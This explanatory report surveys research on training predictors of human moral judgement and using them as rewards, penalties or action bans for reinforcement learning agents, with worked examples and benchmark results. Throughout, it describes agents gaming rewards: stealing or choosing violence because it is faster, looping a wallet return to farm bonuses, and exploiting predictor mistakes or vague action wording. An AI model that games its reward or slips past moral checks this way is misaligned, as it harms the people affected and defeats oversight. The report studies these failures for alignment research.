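# Learned predictors of human moral judgement as rewards or regularisers for open-ended reinforcement learning agents

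## What is being proposed, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The method has produced champion-level Go programs and agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The reward usually measures only progress on a task, so an agent that gets its points by stealing scores as well as one that gets them honestly, unless the designer anticipated stealing and added a penalty for it.

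One proposed remedy is to add a moral predictor, a second model that estimates how people would judge an action, usually from a short written description. The predictor scores what the agent does, or is about to do, and this score is combined with the task reward. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* that a model that can predict widely shared moral judgements may let developers "eventually regularize open-ended reinforcement learning agents". Their experiments tested only whether language models could classify written scenarios, and they left the application to agents for later.

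### A robot at the pharmacy

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) introduces the problem with examples that include an agent robbing a pharmacy to get a drug. A milder version of this example is enough to define the terms.

Suppose a robot has to bring home some medicine. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, meaning where the robot stands and what it is holding. An *action* is one thing the robot can do in that state, such as joining the queue or walking out of the door. The *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state. The *task reward* is the number the environment returns, here 20 points for bringing the medicine home and minus 1 for every step on the way.

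The robot has just taken the box from the shelf. It can walk straight out and be home in 3 steps, or pay first and be home in 8. The *Q-value* of an action is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking it, so a well-trained robot assigns 20 − 3 = 17 to walking out and 20 − 8 = 12 to paying. It steals because walking out has the higher Q-value, and neither Q-value includes the effect on the pharmacist.

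The robot does not start out knowing these values. It learns them with an update rule such as the one Wu and Lin use:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The current state and action are s and a, the reward is r, and the next state and action are s′ and a′. After each step, the robot moves its old estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward it has just received and its estimate for what comes next. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but in the pharmacy calculations γ is 1.

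A moral predictor added to this robot receives the sentence "I walk out without paying for the medicine" and returns, say, 0.95 as the probability that people would call this wrong. As a reward, the score becomes part of r, and the robot collects moral points along with task points. The robot learns to pay if a penalty of 10 lowers the Q-value of walking out to 7, but keeps stealing if a penalty of 4 lowers it only to 13. As a regulariser, the score enters the training objective only as a penalty, so the robot maximises task reward minus some weight times predicted wrongness and gains nothing extra from acts that people would praise. A moral reward made up only of penalties is equivalent to this. As a ban, the prediction rules out the action regardless of its reward, so the robot pays even if queuing takes a hundred steps.

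### What task rewards leave out

Some old text adventures reward players for harmful actions. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) studied 25 games by the 1980s company Infocom, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Over six months, a team of students went through more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelled every morally relevant event. The researchers then followed expert walkthroughs, which take a direct route to the full score, and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels. In one scene, the player earns points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way. In another, helping an old man earns no points, and blowing pepper into a butler's face carries no penalty.

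The figure does not estimate how often task rewards in general are given for harmful actions. The annotators marked an action as immoral if it had a bad aspect, even one that other considerations might outweigh, and adventure games often involve burglary and fighting monsters. But the walkthroughs contain few needless immoral acts, so much of the harm in them is part of reaching a full score, and an agent would encounter it just by getting better at these games.

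An agent can also learn to do harm just because it is quicker. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, built a small text world in which a superhero must stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber takes fewer steps than doing the informant a favour and talking the robber into surrender. An agent trained only on the task reward learned to favour the violent route.

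Training on a great deal of text about right and wrong may not be enough to make agents built on large language models act morally. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports tests in which language models played repeated games where acting morally meant giving up some payoff. The share of morally aligned moves ranged from 7.9% to 76.3%, depending on the model.

Writing the missing penalties down as rules is difficult. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) repeats an argument by the AI researcher Nate Soares that an open world contains infinitely many undesirable outcomes, so a capable agent can defeat the purpose of a set of rules without breaking any of them. Small details can also change whether an act is acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that taking a penny lying on the street is usually fine, but taking cash from a wallet lying there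 is not. Rules can also conflict with each other. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) recalls an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot endangers its human colleagues by standing still, because a step in either direction makes it more likely to break one of its laws.

Training an agent can require more moral judgements than people can realistically supply. The Jiminy Cricket experiments used up to 15,000 training steps in each of 125 runs for a single method, so a person judging every step could have to make almost 1.9 million judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid such "unrealistically dense human feedback". Frazier and colleagues also observe that an agent that learns its values while acting may do harm until it has finished learning them. Developers can instead train a predictor of human moral judgement beforehand and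 consult it as often as they like.

### Agents without a last task

An open-ended agent keeps learning over a stream of new tasks or situations with no fixed end. Rules and supervision are least adequate when nobody knows in advance what the agent will be doing.

Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) emphasises the system around the agent, which must keep producing challenges that are both new and learnable. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes agents that have no predefined final objective and must adapt to any situation in their domain. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent can produce new and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. For each level of expected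 reward, they consider the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a working example from Google DeepMind. SIMA 2 is an agent, built on the company's Gemini model, that plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image with keyboard and mouse. The team put it into ASKA, a Viking survival game absent from its training, and let it improve without further human demonstrations. In the full set-up, one Gemini model proposes a task that looks achievable from the current state, and the agent attempts it. A second model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold for success. The agent trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

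The scoring rubric includes whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. Neither criterion would lower the score of an agent that was told to gather berries and took them from a neighbour's store. A moral predictor would be fairly easy to add to this loop, because the loop already uses a model's judgements. It is much less clear whether the predictor's judgements would remain sound as the tasks became less like its training examples, a problem known as distribution shift. The Jiminy Cricket agents provide little evidence about this, because each learned a single game with fixed puzzles and scoring.

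### From counting behaviour to predicting judgement

The ethics shaping of Wu and Lin had no model of moral judgement in it. They assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they happen to be doing, and that records of ordinary behaviour therefore contain the ethics an agent needs. From such records they estimated how likely people are to take each action in each state, and they added an extra term H to the task reward:

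- H = −c₁ · D if the agent is likelier than people to take the action, and people almost never take it;
- H = +c₂ · D if people are likelier than the agent to take the action, and people usually take it;
- H = 0 otherwise.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's action probabilities in that state differ from people's. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the penalty and the bonus.

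In one test of ethics shaping, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk, earning 20 points for the milk and minus 1 for every other move. Sixteen babies sit on the grid, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts it, and entering a quiet baby's square hurts it. The task reward doesn't include either effect, and 48,620 different routes reach the milk in the minimum of 18 steps, so the robot can behave well with little or no loss of task reward. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more. It comforted even more than the people in the data did, because it planned whole routes while they wandered.

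However, those people were simulated random walkers that Wu and Lin had programmed to spare quiet babies and comfort crying ones 95% of the time. The experiment shows that an agent can recover a rule planted in the data, but not whether real behaviour is good enough to learn morality from. Frequencies are also an imprecise measure of morality, since an action that people almost never take may be wicked or merely unusual, and a table of counts gives no guidance in a state that nobody has visited.

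Frazier and colleagues modelled what a culture approves of, rather than what people do. They used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so every sentence comes with a moral label. They trained classifiers on half of 1,387 such sentences and tested them on the other half. They proposed the result as a "prior", a starting belief about which actions are acceptable, which an agent could later refine by imitating people. Because the classifier works on language, it can score any action that someone can describe, even if nobody has done it before.

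In 2021, Al Nahian and colleagues became the first to test whether such a prior could guide an agent. In one of their worlds, a post office clerk earns points for stamping forms and forgoes possible points by stopping to help a customer. They kept the environment's reward apart from the classifier's "normative" reward so that the task designer could concentrate on the task and leave values to a separate component. In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues presented an "artificial conscience" for the Jiminy Cricket games. A language model trained on everyday moral judgements flagged actions as immoral, and the agent's Q-value for a flagged action dropped by 10, which in practice banned it. The agents did less harm at nearly the same score, though they completed under 4% of the games on average.

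Much of this work has since replaced the classifier with an LLM judge, a large language model that a developer prompts to score or compare behaviour. The judge needs a description of the standard, but no moral training set of its own. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) fine-tunes an agent that has already learned its task, using feedback from language models instead of people. The agent can itself be a language model, as in *MoralReason* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train such agents to apply a chosen moral framework in scenarios they have not seen before. LLM judges are also used well beyond ethics. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screen interfaces, describes LLM judges as general-purpose rewards for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules.

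Recent papers have also changed what the judge scores. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained language models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. The reward was the game payoff plus half of a judge's score for the moral reasoning the model wrote before it moved. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a single model writes competing moral arguments from an assigned standpoint, such as utilitarianism, and then compares them in pairs. Its verdicts serve as the reward.

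The later proposals are less closely tied to human judgement. The comic-strip classifier learned from labels that human authors supplied. Singh's judge applies whatever moral standards its developer trained into it, and Singh says nobody has checked it against human moral judgements. The self-judging model rated the quality of arguments much as human annotators do, but people can rate an argument for an assigned position highly without agreeing with the position.

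### RLHF and hand-written moral rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chatbots, also trains a model to predict people's judgements and uses it as a reward. But in RLHF people say which of two outputs they prefer, for any reason, so the reward model learns a single score that combines usefulness, style and decency. Early work of this kind taught a simulated robot to do backflips, and Hendrycks and colleagues contrast such task-specific preferences with the broad, transferable ones they hoped to capture. A moral predictor predicts only whether people would call an act wrong, but across a far wider range of situations. Its score also stays separate from the ordinary reward, so a developer can change its weight or turn it into a ban. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues for a similar separation on philosophical grounds,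 holding that maximising the ordinary reward makes a policy rational given the agent's self-interest, and that morality needs its own reward function.

Other researchers write that moral reward by hand. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes AJAR, a framework with one symbolic judge for each moral value. After every action, each judge weighs explicit arguments for and against it and computes a number, and the system combines these numbers with the task reward. From there, the method works much as it would with a learned predictor. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews the field up to the start of 2024 and lists 22 papers that change the reward, 8 that change the policy, and only a handful that change anything else.

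Tennant and colleagues place all these methods on a scale from explicit rules to pure learning, with RLHF at the learned end because it uses no explicitly stated moral principles. They favour the middle, where an agent learns from rewards that people have derived from named moral principles. They argue that rules are easy to inspect but hard to make complete, while learned values adapt to new situations but come without guarantees and are prone to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the measured reward while defeating its purpose. A learned moral predictor sits nearer the learned end and shares its weaknesses. A written penalty for leaving a shop without paying works every time in the pharmacy, but it doesn't cover a dropped wallet that the robot finds on the way home. The predictor returns a score for the wallet too, but with no guarantee that the score is right.

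## How is a model taught to predict moral judgements, and how accurate is it?

A moral predictor usually starts as a general language model, which has learned the patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on descriptions of behaviour that people have labelled. For the artificial conscience in the Jiminy Cricket games, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. A model trained this way can also score the pharmacy robot's sentence, "I walk out without paying for the medicine".

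### From a sentence to a score

Training starts with labelled examples, which for RoBERTa came from a dataset named ETHICS. Hendrycks and colleagues paid online workers to write pairs of short first-person scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does something that is not clearly wrong. The two had to be worded similarly, so a worker might have written "I walked out without paying for the medicine" and "I walked out after paying for the medicine". A model that only associated "walked out" with theft would get one of them wrong. Five other workers labelled each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed.

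During fine-tuning, the model turns each scenario into a long list of numbers, and a final layer condenses the list into a single number, z. The logistic function converts z into a probability that the scenario carries the label "wrong":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 0 for the theft, p is 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. Training is meant to reduce a quantity called the loss, which is −log p for a scenario labelled "wrong" and −log(1 − p) for one labelled "not wrong". For a scenario labelled "wrong", the loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and only 0.05 at p = 0.95. After each batch of scenarios, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on each example two or four times.

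The trained model can score unlabelled sentences. Commands in a text game are bare phrases such as "walk out without paying for the medicine", so the Jiminy Cricket program adds "I" at the start and a full stop at the end. If the model gives the robot's sentence a score of z = 2.94, the probability is 0.95.

This number estimates how likely people are to call the act wrong, not how wrong it is. When Hendrycks and colleagues examined the errors of BERT-base, a smaller model from Google, they found a probability of 99.7% for "I kicked my dog" and 97% for "I converted human bodies into atoms for paperclips". An agent penalised in proportion to this probability would receive a slightly larger penalty for kicking the dog.

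The last step is to turn the probability into a yes-or-no flag by setting a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues generated 100 candidate actions at every step of expert walkthroughs of the games, then set the threshold at 0.39, where the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless candidates. The robot's theft scored 0.95, so it is flagged. Even at that 10% rate, many flags can be wrong. If 5 of the 100 candidates were immoral and the classifier caught all of them, it would also flag 9 or 10 harmless ones, about two-thirds of all its flags. Setting the threshold this way also requires moral labels from the games, which a developer would not have for a new environment.

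With an LLM judge, the developer skips the fine-tuning and prompts the model for a verdict, sometimes including a few labelled examples in the prompt. The remaining steps are the same.

### What the labels stand for

In the *Goofus & Gallant* data, the label records which of the two boys performed the action. Frazier and colleagues took the text of strips from 1995 to 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that the names would not give away the answer. After fine-tuning on half of the sentences, a BERT model labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly, compared with 61.4% before fine-tuning. Twenty people who labelled sentences from the strip matched the comic's labels 81.8% of the time. BERT had trained on nearly 700 examples of the comic's own verdicts, while the people had to decide whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, so BERT's higher score does not mean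 that it had better moral judgement.

Frazier and colleagues then tested the classifier on fiction for older readers, using *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and a set of science-fiction plot summaries from fan websites. With no further training, it scored 74.1% on *Plotto* and 65.0% on the science fiction. Always choosing the more common label would have scored about as well, since the error rates in the paper imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* sentences and 63% of the science-fiction ones had the same label. The classifier's answers still correlated with the labels at 0.34 and 0.38, where 0 is chance, so some of what it had learned applied to the new texts. After extra training on labelled sentences from each collection, its accuracy rose to 83.8% and 87.4%.

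ETHICS is about a hundred times larger, with more than 130,000 examples in five parts. The table shows what each part tests and how RoBERTa-large performed on it.

| Part of ETHICS | What the model has to predict | Chance | Normal test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 6.3% | 56.7% | 38.0% |
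| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role such as teacher, is reasonable | 6.3% | 60.3% | 30.8% |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait, such as honesty, fits what someone did | 8.2% | 53.0% | 25.5% |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | 50.0% | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way | 50.0% | 90.4% | 63.4% |

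Chance accuracy is low for justice, deontology and virtue because the model gets credit only if it labels a whole group of related examples correctly. For the utilitarian part, the model instead assigns each situation a number U for its pleasantness. The loss is −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ is the logistic function and s₁ is the situation that people ranked as more pleasant, so training pushes U(s₁) above U(s₂). U measures well-being rather than wrongdoing, so falling ill should get a low value even though it is not immoral.

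The Jiminy Cricket predictor was trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that it scored 63.4% on the hard test. The ETHICS team filled this test with difficult cases by repeatedly training two small language models on most of the data and selecting the remaining examples on which they did worst. BERT-base scored 48.7% on the hard test, slightly below chance. On more ordinary examples, RoBERTa-large scored 90.4%. These scores don't measure how well the predictor did in the games, where the scenarios were terse commands produced by a program. In the games, it gave a randomly chosen immoral action a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

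ETHICS also deliberately leaves out contested questions. The researchers did not ask for scenarios about divisive subjects such as capital punishment. Just over half of the commonsense scenarios are longer posts from a Reddit forum, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them agreed. A model's accuracy on ETHICS therefore measures how well it judges cases that most people find easy.

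Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi, the largest of these efforts, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Delphi outputs words as well as labels, such as "good" for "helping a friend" and "bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), lists five source datasets but concentrates on the first four: Social Chemistry, ETHICS, Moral Stories, Social Bias Frames and Scruples. Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday life, supplies about 1.5 million of the examples.

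Many of Delphi's 1.7 million training examples are variations on the same human judgements. For instance, the team changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and trained Delphi to reject the altered version. They also rephrased statements as questions and combined actions with different contexts. The labels cover manners as well as morals, so Delphi classifies throwing a meatball as rude and killing a bear as wrong. A developer who used Delphi to penalise an agent would have to decide how large the penalty for rudeness should be.

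Crowdworkers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers on 1,000 unseen examples from the Norm Bank. GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5%, both without examples in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not give language models enough moral sense and that developers should teach it explicitly. However, GPT-3 rose to 82.8% with worked examples in the prompt. A handful of examples can hardly teach a model much morality, so a good part of the gap probably came from the format of the answers, which Delphi had learned in training. Better evidence for Delphi is its lead of 16.1 percentage points over GPT-3 on 259 situations that the team wrote separately, including variations with added context.

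### Current models

These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. The newest model in the original ETHICS experiments was GPT-3, from 2020. The Delphi paper was published in 2025, but the newest model it compares with Delphi is GPT-4.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested newer models on 500 ETHICS scenarios. They collected new labels from three people per scenario and compared each model's answers with the majority label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority 88.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 88.3%. The people agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, so there was little room to do better. The three models scored between 91% and 94% on commonsense morality, and each did worst on either justice or virtue. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier 63.4%, because the new test used different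 scenarios, new labels and a different scoring method.

The annotators and the models also marked which of ten moral principles, such as harm, honesty and gratitude, lay behind their commonsense verdicts. The researchers measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. Machidon and colleagues argue that a model can reach the same verdicts as people on different moral grounds, and might then generalise differently to new cases. The difference between 0.42 and 0.35 is modest, though, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The overlap among the three leading models was 0.69, which is more worrying for anyone planning to use several LLM judges as a safeguard, because models that are more alike than people are may share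 their mistakes.

Smaller models are less reliable. Singh tested three open models from 2024 on 200 ETHICS questions about commonsense morality and duties. Gemma-2-9B scored 81.0%, above the larger Gemma-2-27B at 78.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.5%. Some of the weakness comes from how developers elicit answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports a method in which a model labels examples, choosing labels that fit together well, and then trains on them. With no new human labels, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on commonsense morality from 67% to 96% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 65% to 86%. Most of the necessary knowledge must already have been in the models, but some of it may have come from the test itself, since ETHICS has been public since 2020 and could well be in their training text.

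### Wording, viewpoint and order

Changing a single word could change an early predictor's judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues gave BERT-base a sentence in which the narrator urged a woman to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool". The model's predicted probability that this was wrong was 37% when the narrator "advised" her and 63% when the narrator "commanded" her. That difference is morally relevant, but in another version, changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability from 55% to 46%. RoBERTa's pleasantness scores had similar faults. A half-full cup scored 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7, and winning $100,000 scored higher than winning $101,101.

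Delphi had the same problem. Jiang and colleagues generated about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, but only 0.2% when "have" was changed to "should have". Part of the difference may be that "have" can be read as describing the world as it is.

The team also tried a hybrid system as a remedy. It generates paraphrases of a situation, splits the situation into parts and has Delphi judge each one. It adds verdicts from hand-written rules such as "do not kill", then searches for a large set of verdicts with few contradictions and takes the majority verdict from that set. For "mass genocide for greater good", the other verdicts outvote Delphi's verdict that achieving a greater good is positive. The hybrid gained 3.7 points on difficult questions that the public had put to Delphi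 but lost 2.0 points on the Norm Bank.

Small edits affect current models much less. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 dilemmas posted to the same kind of Reddit forum in early 2025, keeping the conflict the same, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decide who was at fault. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share as changed when the models judged an unchanged text again. Changing the point of view, for example from "I" to "the main person", altered 24.3%.

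The form of the prompt had an even larger effect. In a sample of 1,200 dilemmas and rewritten versions, prompts that differed in matters such as whether the explanation came before or after the verdict produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher on typical posts, because the sample had equal numbers from four verdict categories, which gave extra weight to unusual and ambiguous cases. The inconsistency is still a serious problem for a reward, because what the robot learns could depend on whether its log is written as "I walk out" or "the robot walks out", and on whether the judge's explanation comes before or after its verdict.

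The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' moral judgements match people's well for prompts in some languages and poorly in others.

Order is easier to test than wording, because swapping two options should never change the answer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports that swapping them changed a small Gemma-4 model's verdict in 14.3% of cases on 680 ambiguous scenarios. Training the model on its own judgements of moral arguments cut this to 6.6%. But its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also remained just as likely to side with the narrator. When the same conflict was told from each side, it agreed with both narrators in about 44% of cases.

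### Missing context and misplaced confidence

The robot could also phrase its action as "walk out". The Jiminy Cricket program would turn that into "I walk out.", which the classifier would have no basis for flagging because it doesn't mention medicine or payment. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in the comic-strip classifier. It classifies each sentence without any information about earlier events, so it could miss that an act acceptable in one room of a game is theft in the next.

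The opposite mistake occurs when an unmentioned fact would excuse the act. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong because its labels assume ordinary circumstances, but a firefighter may have to break in to save someone. Delphi can take such facts into account if the description includes them. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The prediction therefore depends heavily on which facts are included by the program that writes the description, and accuracy tests on finished sentences do not assess that program.

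A predictor should also make less confident predictions when people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models' uncertainty could distinguish about 1,000 Reddit posts with roughly evenly split votes from clear-cut ones. It did so 69% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 58% for BERT-large, where chance is 50%. A predictor may therefore give a score of 0.95 to a case on which half of the voters disagreed. The pleasantness model had no way to withhold a score, so it would score even the meaningless string "jdkfjlsd".

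Evidence on newer models is more mixed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 dilemmas fifteen times and measured how much its verdicts varied, on a scale from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly spread over all five options). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055. Such low variation does not prove overconfidence, because many of the dilemmas may have had an obvious answer. Rewriting a dilemma was most likely to change a model's verdict when its repeated verdicts on the original varied. Variation across repeated answers could therefore be a rough warning that a moral score is unreliable, although it would miss errors that a model repeats every time.

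Making a model more cautious also has drawbacks. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, adding four worked examples to the prompt made the Gemma-4 model's verdicts much less sensitive to order, but it also increased the number of clear-cut scenarios the model classified as irresolvable from 5 to 32 out of 587. An agent that deferred to a person whenever the model classified a scenario as irresolvable would interrupt people over questions with obvious answers.

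### What average accuracy leaves unmeasured

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, so missing a murder lowers a predictor's score as much as missing a rude remark or flagging a harmless act. In the Jiminy Cricket games, the classifier trained on pleasantness was worse overall at recognising immoral actions than the commonsense classifier, scoring 59.4% against 72.5% on the comparison of random pairs. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues found that agents using the pleasantness classifier committed fewer acts in the gravest category, which includes killing and torture. A developer who chose between the two on accuracy alone would have picked the classifier whose agents committed more of these acts.

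The right balance between misses and false alarms also depends on how the agent uses the score. A false alarm can make a task impossible to finish if the agent is barred from taking flagged actions, but it reduces the reward only slightly if the score is applied as a small penalty.

Test accuracy is also measured on questions that the agent did not choose. During training, the agent's own behaviour determines which actions the predictor has to judge, and actions that earn more reward become more frequent. Suppose a predictor is right about 98 of the robot's 100 possible actions, and one of its two mistakes is to approve a theft that saves five steps. The robot will learn to choose that theft every time it needs medicine, so the predictor will be wrong about the action that matters most, despite its 98% accuracy.

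## How can a predicted judgement change what an agent learns or does?

At every step of a text game, an agent lists possible actions, picks one, receives a reward and updates its Q-values. Developers can use a moral predictor's score at any of these points. Reward shaping and constraints change what the agent learns from, policy shaping changes which action it picks, and action distillation changes which actions it lists.

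Suppose an adventurer at a castle gate can take a lantern, steal a purse or lie to the guard, and the game ends after this choice. For each action, the agent has learned a Q-value, which here equals the task reward, and a predictor estimates the probability f that people would call it wrong. "Take lantern" has Q = 2 and f = 0.05, "steal purse" has Q = 5 and f = 0.9, and "lie to guard" has Q = 4 and f = 0.45. Without the predictor, the agent steals the purse because that action has the highest Q-value.

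### A price on wrongness

Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the task reward before the agent learns from it:

r′ = r − λc

Here c is the predicted wrongness of the action, and λ is the number of game points the agent loses per unit of wrongness. The designer can set c to f, or to 1 when f exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same.

When c equals f, the adventurer steals the purse if λ is below about 2.2, lies to the guard if λ is between 2.2 and 5, and takes the lantern if λ is above 5. If the purse were worth 50 points, λ would have to be above 56 to prevent the theft. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how many points the game gives for wrongdoing before choosing λ. Al Nahian and colleagues warn that a sum of two rewards is hard to tune for this reason, and that the agent may learn a compromise that neither follows norms nor completes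 the task.

Two of their own agents multiplied the rewards instead. One multiplied the environment's reward by the difference between the comic-strip classifier's scores for "normative" and "non-normative". This avoids choosing λ, but the moral score has no effect when the environment's reward is zero. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive reward. If an action loses the agent 1 point and its moral score is −2, the agent receives a reward of 2 for an action that both the game and the classifier scored negatively. Subtracting a penalty avoids both problems.

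Subtracting a penalty proportional to the predictor's score causes a problem when the predictor gives small scores to harmless actions, because the penalties add up over a long route. In the pharmacy example, stealing was worth 17 points and paying was worth 12. Suppose λ is 10 and the predictor scores the theft at 0.95 and every harmless step at 0.1. The honest route has eight harmless steps, so its penalties total 8 points and reduce its value to 4. The theft route has two harmless steps and the theft itself, so its penalties total 11.5 points and reduce its value to 5.5. The robot therefore steals. With a threshold of 0.5 and a fixed penalty of 10, only the theft is penalised. The theft route is then worth 7 points and the honest route 12, so the robot pays.

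### Why the penalty has to change the best policy

Reward shaping was originally a way of speeding up learning. If an agent gets a reward only at the end of a maze, a designer can add small rewards for progress, but badly chosen ones may distract the agent from the exit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never does this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

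F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it. When the discount factor γ is 1, this is because the extra rewards along a route cancel out, except for the potentials at the two ends, so routes with the same start and finish gain or lose the same amount.

This property would make a moral penalty useless. Suppose a designer gives the state "outside the shop with unpaid medicine" a potential of −10 and every other state, including home, a potential of 0. The robot loses 10 points when it walks out of the shop and gets them back when it reaches home. Stealing is still worth 17 and paying 12, so the robot steals. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting Q-value of every action in state s. Adding the same amount to every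 action cannot change which one is best.

A moral penalty must instead apply to the act itself and not be cancelled by later rewards, as −λc does. But Ng and colleagues also proved that extra rewards of any other form can make the agent learn a policy that is worse at the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A moral penalty is meant to worsen task performance in some cases, as when the honest robot gives up five points, but no theorem limits this effect to the cases the designer had in mind.

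Rewards for good acts are particularly risky because an agent may be able to collect them repeatedly. For example, a robot given a bonus for returning a lost wallet might drop the wallet and return it again and again. Potential-based rewards don't give agents a way to gain reward by repeating a loop, and neither do penalties, because a penalty never adds reward. A penalty can still make doing nothing more attractive than doing the task, especially if the predictor scores ordinary actions as slightly wrong.

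### Changing the choice and leaving the reward alone

In policy shaping, the agent uses the predictor's scores when it picks an action. The artificial conscience that Hendrycks and colleagues built for the Jiminy Cricket games subtracts a fixed amount k from the Q-value of any action whose score exceeds a threshold τ:

- Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − k if f(a) > τ;
- Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise.

They write k as γ, which is also the usual symbol for the discount factor. They also tried a soft version, which has no threshold and subtracts an amount in proportion to the score:

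Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − k · f(a)

The table shows both rules applied to the adventurer, with k = 10 and τ = 0.5. The last column shows a one-off reward penalty of 0.5 for any action above the threshold, the same size Hendrycks and colleagues used when they tested reward shaping.

| Action | Q | f | Hard policy shaping | Soft policy shaping | Reward penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take lantern | 2 | 0.05 | 2 | **1.5** | 2 |
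| Steal purse | 5 | 0.9 | −5 | −4 | **4.5** |
| Lie to guard | 4 | 0.45 | **4** | −0.5 | 4 |

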